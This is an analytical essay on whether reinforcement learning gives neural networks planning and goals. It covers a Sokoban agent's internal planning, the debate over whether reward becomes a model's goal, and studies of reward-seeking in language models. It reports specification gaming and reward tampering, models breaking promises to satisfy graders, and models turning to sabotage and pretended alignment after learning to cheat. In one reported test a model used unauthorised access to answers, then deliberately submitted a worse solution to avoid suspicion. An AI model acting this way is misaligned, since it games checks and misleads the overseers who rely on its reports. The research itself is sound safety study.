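Finally, the directions compete at each square. Suppose "down" has a value of 0.6 at the box and "right" still has 0.5, and in each round each direction loses half of the other's value. After one round the values are 0.35 and 0.2, and after two they are 0.25 and 0.025, so the value for "down" is now ten times the value for "right". In the real network each direction also reinforces itself, so the winning value doesn't fade away. Once one route has won, other channels compute how the agent must walk to push the box along it,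 and a last group picks out the next move.

Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores the later move in a long-term channel, where the competition doesn't suppress it, and transfers it to a short-term channel after the first box has passed.

### Tests of the procedure

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by removing what the channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute their values from the current picture. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. Memory of the plan therefore matters much more than the network's other memory. The network could still solve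 some levels without remembering the plan, perhaps because it can form a new short plan at every move.

They also tried to change the agent's next action by editing the channels. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 53.2% for the agent-movement channels, which affect behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits to the channels that pick out the next move succeeded about 99% of the time, but those channels come so late in the computation that editing them reveals little about planning.

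Other edits targeted particular steps of the procedure. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. In a level where a path ran into a wall, they made the negative values at the wall positive, and the plan went through the wall. This is strong evidence that negative values cause the pruning, at least in that level. Across 512 levels, the same kind of edit prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

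The account also explains some of the network's failures. On boards much larger than those in training, the values in a path fade before the path reaches its destination. The original network could solve simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, it solved zigzags up to 25 by 25 without retraining.

Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting point, developed similar path channels and kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition. These networks were more alike than the small networks that learned modular addition, whose frequencies varied with the starting point. The network's design may be one reason. Its memory is already laid out like the board, and its kernels naturally move information one square at a time, so extending a path square by square is an easy algorithm for it to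 learn. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network that has no memory, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

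### Whether planning developed gradually

Researchers saved copies of these networks during training, so they could look for the stage between reflexes and planning that shard theory leaves unexplained. Bush and colleagues examined copies saved every million steps over the first 50 million steps, a fifth of the training run. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more levels the agent solved when given five steps of thinking time. The two measures were strongly correlated. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could read its plans fairly well.

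We would expect this if the plans caused the benefit, but two abilities that both improve with training will be correlated anyway. The probes also predict the agent's own future behaviour, which is hard to do by any method while the agent still moves almost at random. The edits are better evidence that the plans matter.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from thinking time was present after 70 million of the 2 billion training steps. The benefit grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then plateaued on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. They suggest that the network got better at judging when to think on medium levels, so forced delays became less useful.

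In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the competition between directions. They measured the average strength of the connections from each direction's channel to itself, and of the connections between different directions, and combined them in the formula

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The result is +1 when each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others, and −1 when it does the opposite. It was about −1 for the first 10 million steps and rose to +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers call this a rapid phase transition.

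However, this measure exaggerates how sudden the change was. It reaches +1 as soon as the two strengths have the right signs, however weak the connections are. Strengths of 0.001 and −0.001 give +1, and so do 0.5 and −0.2, which are roughly the values at the end of training. The connections were close to zero when the measure began to change early in training, and they kept strengthening gradually long after it reached its maximum. The switch was fairly quick, but it still took about 9 million steps, or at least 75,000 levels of play.

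Training could have built this planning procedure in small steps, because even a weak version would produce short, useful paths. A path that extends two squares from a box can already prevent some mistakes, and one that extends three can prevent more. The experiment with larger boards shows that modestly stronger weights make the paths longer. Training could plausibly have lengthened them in the same way, although nobody has checked by measuring plan length at each stage of training.

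The variety of levels probably helped too. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on more varied sets did. They thought a large collection provides a natural sequence from easy levels to hard ones. This fits Huang and colleagues' results on problems that get harder in small steps.

### Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser

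Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network settles whether there are mesa-optimisers that act in an environment. Earlier researchers had argued that some language-model-like networks optimise internally, but those networks fitted a statistical model to their input and didn't choose actions. The Sokoban network plans internally and, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, has learned a value function that differs from the reward.

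Taufeeque and colleagues use "value function" here to mean the strengths of the paths. Targets add positive values and obstacles add negative ones, the kernels spread both along the paths, and the network selects the stronger path. The training method uses a separate value function, which has its own output. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network computes that output by counting the active squares in its path channels.

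The reward penalises every step, so an agent that represented the reward accurately would give longer routes lower values, but this network's path strengths don't record length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one connects first. Similarly, if water entered a maze at both ends, the two streams would tend to meet first along a short route.

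Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this by placing two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer path. When the longer path needed three more squares instead of two, the network chose the shorter one. It favoured the path that connected first or most strongly, which is a proxy for the shorter path. In ordinary levels, these are nearly always the same path.

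Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly we read Hubinger and colleagues' two requirements, search and an explicit objective. The network develops alternative paths and selects between them based on whether each leads to a target or a wall. This seems to meet the 2024 definition of search, which allowed partial plans, so the later findings weaken the group's earlier conclusion. But the network compares directions at individual squares and doesn't score complete plans.

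The objective is less explicit than the search. Some channels represent where the targets are, but no known part of the network represents the condition that every box should be on a target. The tendency to connect boxes to targets is built into the marks where paths start and the kernels that extend them. In Carlsmith's terms, the goal is mixed up with the ability to pursue it. One couldn't give this network a different objective and expect the same machinery to pursue it, as one could with a chess program that scores positions by a separate formula.

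However, the planning is more robust than simple rules usually are. Bush and colleagues found that the network still formed routes from boxes to targets in levels where the agent was missing. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed it. We can reasonably call such a system a bounded optimiser, provided we don't assume that it could plan toward anything other than moving boxes to targets.

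The experiments provide little evidence that the network has several goals. Its four boxes give it four tasks of the same kind, and when two boxes compete for a target, it changes its plan to accommodate both. Paths compete in a way that resembles the bidding of shards, but they are different routes to the same sort of outcome. The network also tends to push the nearest box onto the nearest target, which earned an immediate reward in training. This tendency seems to result from an unfinished plan rather than a second goal, because extra thinking time often removes it.

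Sokoban was also a poor test of whether a network learns several goals. The maze mouse's training left its target ambiguous. In Sokoban, the reward depended directly on boxes reaching targets and the training levels were numerous and varied, with hundreds of thousands in all, so there were few obvious proxies to learn. The Sokoban network is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce planning, but not that planning tends to come with many proxy goals.

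### Chess and Othello

The answer can differ for networks that play other games. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead on its own, without the search program that normally runs alongside it. Bush and colleagues regard this as evidence of look-ahead but point out that the study didn't investigate a wider ability to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the look-ahead as a few steps long, and note that research on chess networks has explained particular mechanisms but not a whole algorithm. A network could look a few moves ahead in some positions and rely on learned patterns in the rest.

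Othello provides a contrast. Researchers trained a network to predict legal moves from records of games and found that its activations represented the state of the board. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) argues that the network works out the board through many separate rules, each applying to a small part of it, rather than through the compact model of the game suggested by the activations. Finding that a network represents something doesn't show how the network computes it, so the Sokoban researchers had to trace the kernels as well as read the plans.

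Planning also would not have helped the Othello network, because it was trained to predict legal moves, not to win, and whether a move is legal depends only on the current position. Its heuristics are good evidence that a network can do well on a complicated task with a large collection of rules, but much weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning produces in a game like Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

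## Language models trained by reinforcement: whether the goal is reward, task success or something else

Unlike the mouse and the Sokoban player, which began training with no knowledge of the world, a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text when its reinforcement learning begins. That text includes descriptions of reward, automatic graders and AI systems that cheat. This makes it possible for the model to pursue reward itself, which would give it one goal rather than many proxies. It might instead learn a collection of proxies, as the mouse seems to have done, or take on a *persona*, a type of character found in its training text.

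### Why reward need not become the goal

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would choose the reward signal over the pizza. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so the agent need not represent reward internally. Turner argued that policy gradient methods won't produce agents that mainly value reward, though he expected some agents to value it a little.

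He imagines a person who trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, and those computations are about rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns what the button does, but it doesn't press the button itself, because that would teach it to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away. Like the diamond robot, it rejects changes that would weaken its goal.

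The argument assumes that the robot was not already thinking about reward while it worked. If it had been, the same presses would have strengthened those thoughts. Turner accepted this, and said that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes slightly more inclined to pursue reward. But he saw no more reason to expect such thoughts early in training than to expect a robot in a blue room to start thinking about blue walls.

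Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. Turner points out that if the theorems applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would compel everyone to travel there and take it. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so real agents explore far less than the theorems assume.

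### Programs that plan over predicted reward

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objected that some systems do aim at reward. His main example was AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible future moves. The search corrects the network's mistakes, and with enough time it would find the move with the highest reward, whatever proxies the network had learned. Branwen compared the network to a cache, a store of earlier results that only makes the search faster.

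He also pointed to how such programs play when they are ahead. Suppose one move keeps a lead of 20 points and wins 80% of the time, while another keeps a lead of 1 point and wins 95% of the time. A program that gets a reward of 1 for any win chooses the second move, because that move's predicted reward is 0.95 rather than 0.80. Go programs do give up territory in this way to make a win safer, although holding more territory usually correlates with winning.

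Turner replied that searching with a learned evaluator doesn't make the whole system optimise reward. The evaluator might give high scores to something that coincided with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. He would accept Branwen's description if most of the program's skill came from searching over the reward directly.

Branwen is right about what happens with unlimited search, but a real program examines a tiny fraction of the possible games, so its evaluator's proxies can still affect its moves. We also can't tell whether AlphaZero is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because it never has to choose between winning and getting the reward for a win.

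Developers mostly train language models with methods related to REINFORCE and don't build in a search over predicted reward. The objection would apply to these models only if one learned by itself to plan toward a high score, for example in its written reasoning.

### Whether varied training removes the proxies

Chan raised an objection that does apply to policy gradients. As developers train a system on more kinds of task, fewer proxies match the reward in all of them. Training should then favour an agent that pursues reward directly over one that relies on an imperfect proxy. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued similarly that an agent that understands the world well will usually score higher by doing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task.

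Suppose there are 20 possible proxies, and each new kind of task has a 10% chance of making any given proxy stop matching the reward. After 10 kinds of task, about 7 proxies would still match. After 50, there would be only about a one in ten chance that any did, but pursuing reward itself would still work in every task.

But a collection of proxies would work too, if the agent used each one only in the tasks it suited. Chan's argument is therefore much weaker against a set of shards than against a single proxy that governs everything. However, the collection might not cover a new kind of task.

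The goal of doing tasks as the designers intended also survives varied training, provided that graders reward it. Turner noted in 2022 that training on a broad range of tasks would favour the goal of doing the rewarded activities as strongly as the goal of getting reward. The two goals lead to different behaviour only where graders make mistakes. If 2% of tasks give full marks to a cheat and none to honest work, an honest agent loses only 2% of full marks on average, so training might not change it, just as it might not change a mouse that ignores the cheese in rare mazes.

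Steven Byrnes replied to Chan that developers also affect the outcome. Because they don't want systems that game the reward, they will choose methods to avoid this and change or stop a run that goes wrong. Chan answered that developers need a second measure to decide when to stop, and that the whole process then favours agents that do well on both measures. Developers might also judge the system only by the measure they trained it on.

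Turner thought this conflated two processes. Reward changes the network's parameters throughout training, whereas the second measure only helps developers choose among finished runs. Choosing the best of 12 runs amounts to halving the candidates only about 3.6 times.

He also objected that nobody can select for behaviour they never see. Someone hiring a dog-sitter can reject a candidate who steals during the interview, but can only guess what an apparently honest one will do alone in the house. Similarly, good scores in training don't show what an agent would do if it could get reward without doing the task.

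During this discussion, Turner put the chance that agents would mainly pursue reward, or something very close to it, at roughly 2–5%. He put the chance that they would value reward to some extent for its own sake at about 60%, so on his figures reward is more likely to be one goal among several than the only one.

### What pretraining changes

By the end of *pretraining*, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a language model learns to predict text, the model already has a concept of reward. It may well think about its grader while it works, and reward can strengthen those thoughts, so Turner's comparison with blue walls fails.

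Turner has since withdrawn his argument that agents will form other goals before they learn about reward. He said he hadn't understood language models well in 2022 and had been thinking mainly about robots. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, partly because pretraining could give a model a reward-seeking persona as well as the concept of reward. A model that has read many stories about clever AI systems chasing reward, and knows that it is a clever AI system, might behave as they do. He also thinks developers could easily make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser on its own.

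Many people saw the cheating of recent language models as evidence against this prediction. Turner replies that the usual term for this cheating, "reward hacking", covers two kinds of behaviour. One is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well with a solution that meets the letter of the task but defeats its purpose, such as a program that stores the expected answers to its tests instead of computing them. The other is *reward tampering*, which means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner thinks that almost everything observed so far is specification gaming.

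A model's written reasoning may not show whether its goal is reward, task success or something else. If a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also seek reward as a means to something else. It has the goal that Turner argued against only if it seeks reward for its own sake.

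Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, then gave it the opportunity to change its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. A model whose main goal was reward would presumably have done so more often, so the result supports Turner. But the model may have avoided tampering because it had learned that tampering is wrong, and a model can pursue reward without changing the reward function. Later models are also better at recognising how developers train and test them.

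Turner says he would be proved wrong if someone published a system that, given a clear choice, takes reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time across varied situations. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns it. He makes a separate prediction about whether such behaviour would appear without the influence of stereotypes about AI. This could be tested by repeating the result with a model trained on no text about AI.

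These conditions are stricter than his definition of a reward optimiser, which doesn't require an attempt to influence the signal. A model that always put a high score from a grader it had not tampered with ahead of the user's task would meet the definition, but it wouldn't contradict the prediction.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes models cheat more

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model works in customer service and has to send each customer a link to rate it, but it can improve its ratings by leaving out the link when a customer is angry. In another, the model has to summarise articles, but one file is empty, and an invented summary will pass the automatic check.

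The researchers compared four pairs of language models. In each pair, the second model was the first after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model cheated more in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of models trained this way.

Averaged across models, cheating increased in all but one of the settings. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others. We would expect this difference if the models had learned many proxies tied to particular contexts, because their training included many coding problems. The increase outside coding suggests that something more general changed too, such as an interest in scoring well.

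It could also be a change in ability, since some of the first models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't determine how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it produces.

They also told a wider set of models not to use the exploit available in each setting. All but one then cheated less overall, and cheating nearly disappeared in a setting where the model could reach a sales quota by recording invalid sales. This counts against the idea that the models' main goal is a high score, though the instruction may have changed what they predicted would score well.

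In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also became more likely to sabotage code and to pretend to share their developers' aims. A persona may explain why cheating sometimes leads to other misbehaviour, because a model rewarded for cheating may start to behave more generally like a character who cheats. Neither a habit of cheating on tests nor a desire for high scores would obviously lead to sabotage.

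Results from *inoculation prompting* give this explanation some support. Developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so using it no longer implies that the model is dishonest. This reduces the spread of misbehaviour, though it doesn't always prevent it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that rewarded cheating teaches a model to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task, and that inoculation works by bringing the two closer together.

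### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developers want behaves just like one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the two agree. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. According to these, OpenAI's automatic graders reward code with double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, and then compared the code the two copies wrote:

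gap = rate of double quotes when only the grader wants them − rate of double quotes when only the leadership wants them

A positive gap means the grader has more influence than the leadership. The researchers needed to give each copy both preferences, because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a preference that the documents attributed to EU law, reasoning that the leadership must support the law.

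The researchers used documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In one such case, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward this.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They think this model had learned its goal less thoroughly than the other two.

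They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, leadership and EU law. The gaps between the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in some sets of tasks but uncertain in others.

In another experiment, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and the leadership as wanting the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

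| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so the larger change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty.

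These results fit best with a fairly general goal of satisfying the grader, at least in the kinds of task tested. If the late version's goal had simply been to finish its tasks, it would have broken the promise whatever the grader rewarded, and if its main goal had been to obey the leadership, the results would have been the opposite. Unrelated proxies are also a poor explanation, because the model's beliefs about the grader affected its code style, its promises and, in a further test, whether it falsified reports.

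The four versions had the same pretraining, so a persona from pretraining can't explain the change by itself. But reinforcement learning might have strengthened an existing persona, such as an AI system that always tries to please its grader. The experiment can't distinguish this from a goal that training built in some other way.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on one feature of coding style. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the increases.

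The evidence that ordinary training has this effect comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. A model could also respond to beliefs about its grader because it has another goal that requires the grader's approval.

Højmark and colleagues' idea of reward-seeking is also broader than Turner's reward optimiser. When a model breaks its promise, it both finishes the task and satisfies the grader, so it doesn't have to choose between them. In one example closer to Turner's definition, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 disregarded the user to satisfy the grader. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late versions aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%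 of runs. Turner's threshold is 70%, and he also requires an attempt to influence the reward signal.

Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training environments that are easy to cheat in from those that aren't. When researchers steered the model's activations against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So the model was using that representation, which could be a belief about how to succeed or part of a goal, as with the mouse's cheese channels.

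### Which motivations training could select

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares motivations by their *fitness*, meaning how strongly training favours them. It considers three kinds of agent that could all score about as well as possible.

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something closely connected to being the kind of system that training selects.
- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and scores well so that it can pursue that goal later.
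- A *kludge* has many motivations that together earn a high score, although none of them need be aimed at the score.

The kludge is the planner with many proxy goals, though it may not plan at all. The three kinds of model score equally well, so which one results depends on what training favours besides reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that training may favour a single goal that works in every context. A schemer also needs to work out when to stop cooperating, and this reasoning might disappear during training because the schemer never acts on it there.

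This makes fitness-seekers plausible, but Redwood Research considers them far from certain. A single goal may be simpler to describe but harder to reach by small steps. Ruthenis argued that training keeps heuristics that already work, which would favour a kludge, at least for a while. A language model starts reinforcement learning with both useful habits and a concept of reward, so both his argument and Redwood Research's apply to it.

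Even a fitness-seeker with only one goal need not want the total reward for an episode. Policy gradient methods often reinforce each action according to its *return*, which gives later rewards less weight:

return = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.5, a reward of 2 now has a return of 2, while a reward of 3 at the next step has a return of 1.5. An agent that wants the highest return for its current action would take the 2, but one that wants the highest total reward would wait for the 3. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Redwood Research treats the two goals as equivalent in that case, so training would not favour one over the other.

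Another fitness-seeker might want to keep influencing how the AI system behaves after training, even if this means giving up reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview that looks a little like this. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that cared only about its immediate score would have submitted the best answers it had, unless it expected to lose marks for them. But the model might instead have learned to hide cheating as a separate habit.

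OpenAI agents attacked another company during a test. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. This fits an interest in scores better than an interest in doing the task as intended, but it doesn't show whether the agents wanted a high score for its own sake.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the misalignment of current models is still "somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. The experiments are consistent with this, since beliefs about graders can strongly affect a model's choices, but the size of the effect varies between tasks, and a direct instruction can greatly reduce some kinds of cheating.

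Redwood Research also proposes an experiment that would come close to Turner's definition. In an *honest test*, developers would give a model real control over its own training inside an isolated system, tell it so, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that wanted reward on the current episode should do this even if it expected the developers to reject it afterwards. But the model might not believe the offer. If developers trained models to pass the test, they might produce a model that had learned to distrust such offers, or one with a goal that the test can't detect.

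## Tests of whether language models' choices fit one set of goals

Changing a model's beliefs about its grader can show whose wishes influence it most, but not whether its other preferences are consistent with each other. If a model has many proxy goals and trades them off in a stable way, a single ranking of outcomes should predict its choices. If its goals depend on context, the ranking that best predicts its choices should change between situations. If its choices are mostly noise, no ranking should predict them well.

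Researchers have tried to measure whether a language model's choices reflect one set of goals by fitting a ranking to those choices, calculating how well a goal predicts the model's behaviour, and checking whether the model makes the same mistakes every time.

### Fitting a utility function to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They showed language models two events at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

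They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each event an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The predicted chance of choosing event x over event y is

probability of choosing x = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%.

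Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1.2, a parrot 0.6 and a kayak 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose the horse over the parrot 73% of the time, the parrot over the kayak 73% of the time, and the horse over the kayak 88% of the time. If the model usually chose the kayak over the horse, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of averages could reproduce all three choices.

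Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models released before 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families. The more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of events formed a cycle. A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices more accurately in larger models. Larger models valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

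The researchers also tested whether models value some situations as a means to others. In 20 small scenarios, two starting points could each lead to a good or a bad ending, with different probabilities. Larger models' preferences between starting points better matched where those points were likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. The models therefore seem to use information about cause and effect when they rank events, which a planner would also need to do.

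### Wording, order and forced choice

These rankings might reflect the questions more than the models. To check this, Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on questions that they had translated into six other languages, rephrased, given typos, or relabelled with something other than "A" and "B". The fitted utilities remained highly correlated, so minor changes in wording can't explain the results for these two models.

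The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose the first option, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose the second. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the answer format has no option for it. They average the results from both orders, so always choosing "A" counts as an even split between the two options. This makes the utility functions fit much better.

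But a model might also always answer "A" because it can't rank the two options, like the committee that couldn't rank a toy against a pouch of juice. No utility function fits that committee's preferences exactly, but the formula can come very close. For example, the formula could give the full pouch an average of 1.0 and the pouch with a sip missing 0.6, each with a variance of 0.01, and give the toy an average of 0.8 with a variance of 25. It would then predict that the committee will choose the full pouch over the other pouch more than 99% of the time, and will choose the toy over either pouch about half the time.

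The formula can fit a model's choices well even if the model's preferences have some gaps, because it can treat a gap as noise. Larger models were undecided less often, which leaves less room for gaps. A better test would follow Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Researchers could find two events that a model is undecided between, improve one slightly, and see whether the model now prefers it.

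Shard theory predicts that preferences will change with the situation. Mazeika and colleagues placed some of their questions after long records of software work and found that the utilities hardly changed. This is some evidence of stability, but the records were unrelated to the events the model was ranking. A stronger test would use contexts that should activate one goal more than another, as the sight of a doughnut should activate a doughnut shard.

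Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The match was imperfect, and the models did not have to act on their choices. A model could also rank events consistently because it has read a great deal about what people prefer, without trying to bring any of those events about.

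### Whether a good fit means one goal

A good fit is evidence that a model's choices aren't noise and that its preferences don't change with the wording of the question. But it doesn't show how many goals the model has, because several goals traded off at fixed rates produce the same choices as a single goal.

Exchange rates reveal a little more. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

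utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

If two goods have the same value of a, their exchange rate is the same at every quantity. For example, if a is 1 for both goods and their values of b differ by 2.3, one unit of the better good is always worth about ten of the other. If their values of a differ, the rate depends on the quantities offered. GPT-4o's answers implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

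The researchers left out any good that the curve fitted poorly. This makes sense when calculating exchange rates, but the curve might also fit poorly if a model had no stable rate for that good. Someone looking for goals that never merged would want to examine the excluded goods.

Another result is hard to reconcile with one fixed ranking. GPT-4o's choices between money now and more money later fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, in which each extra month of delay matters less than the one before. Suppose a payment n months away keeps 1 / (1 + 0.1n) of its value. An agent with this curve prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, because the later payment is worth only about $923 now. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $455 and $480, so the agent prefers the $1,200, but it will switch to the $1,000 once the year has passed.

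An agent like this could lose money by paying to switch plans and then paying to switch back. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4o would do this, since nobody followed its choices over time. It does show that preferences can look orderly in one set of questions and still conflict across dates.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Fitted utilities describe what a model says it prefers. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a formula for measuring behaviour. The formula calculates how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

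An assumed goal doesn't predict perfect behaviour, because an agent may pursue it clumsily. The formula therefore considers agents at every level of competence and uses the one that predicts the behaviour best:

goal-directedness = average log-probability of the actions under the best such prediction − average log-probability under random choice

In the simplest example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives each move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's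 position.

When an agent's goal is unknown, a program can search many possible utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The best score from the search stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest squares, so a goal narrower than the real one predicted its behaviour better. The method can therefore find a proxy that observers hadn't proposed, provided the search includes it.

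We could also use it to compare one goal with several. Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between cheese and a corner. It chooses the cheese 90% of the time at forks near the corner and 40% of the time at distant forks, and the two kinds of fork are equally common. A fixed preference for cheese predicts cheese 65% of the time at every fork and scores about 0.05, while a preference that depends on the fork's position scores about 0.19.

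The difference measures how much context matters to the mouse's choices. It doesn't show how many goals the mouse has, because a single utility function would score just as high if we split outcomes by context, as Wentworth did. MacDermott and colleagues note a more extreme version of this problem. Any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend directly on its actions. So they say there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. One has to measure effects on something else, such as whether a program works or a customer buys.

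They also prove that if an agent's actions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the agent will score at least as high for that variable as for the target. An agent that plans for next week will therefore look goal-directed about tomorrow. This makes proxies harder to identify. In ordinary play, for example, the score might not separate an agent that wants keys for their own sake from one that wants them only to open chests. Langosco and colleagues could distinguish the two because they changed the game so that the extra keys were useless.

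So far, the method has worked only in very small environments. It requires running many alternative policies in the same environment, which could take far too much computation for a language model doing a real task.

### How likely a policy is to come from a reward

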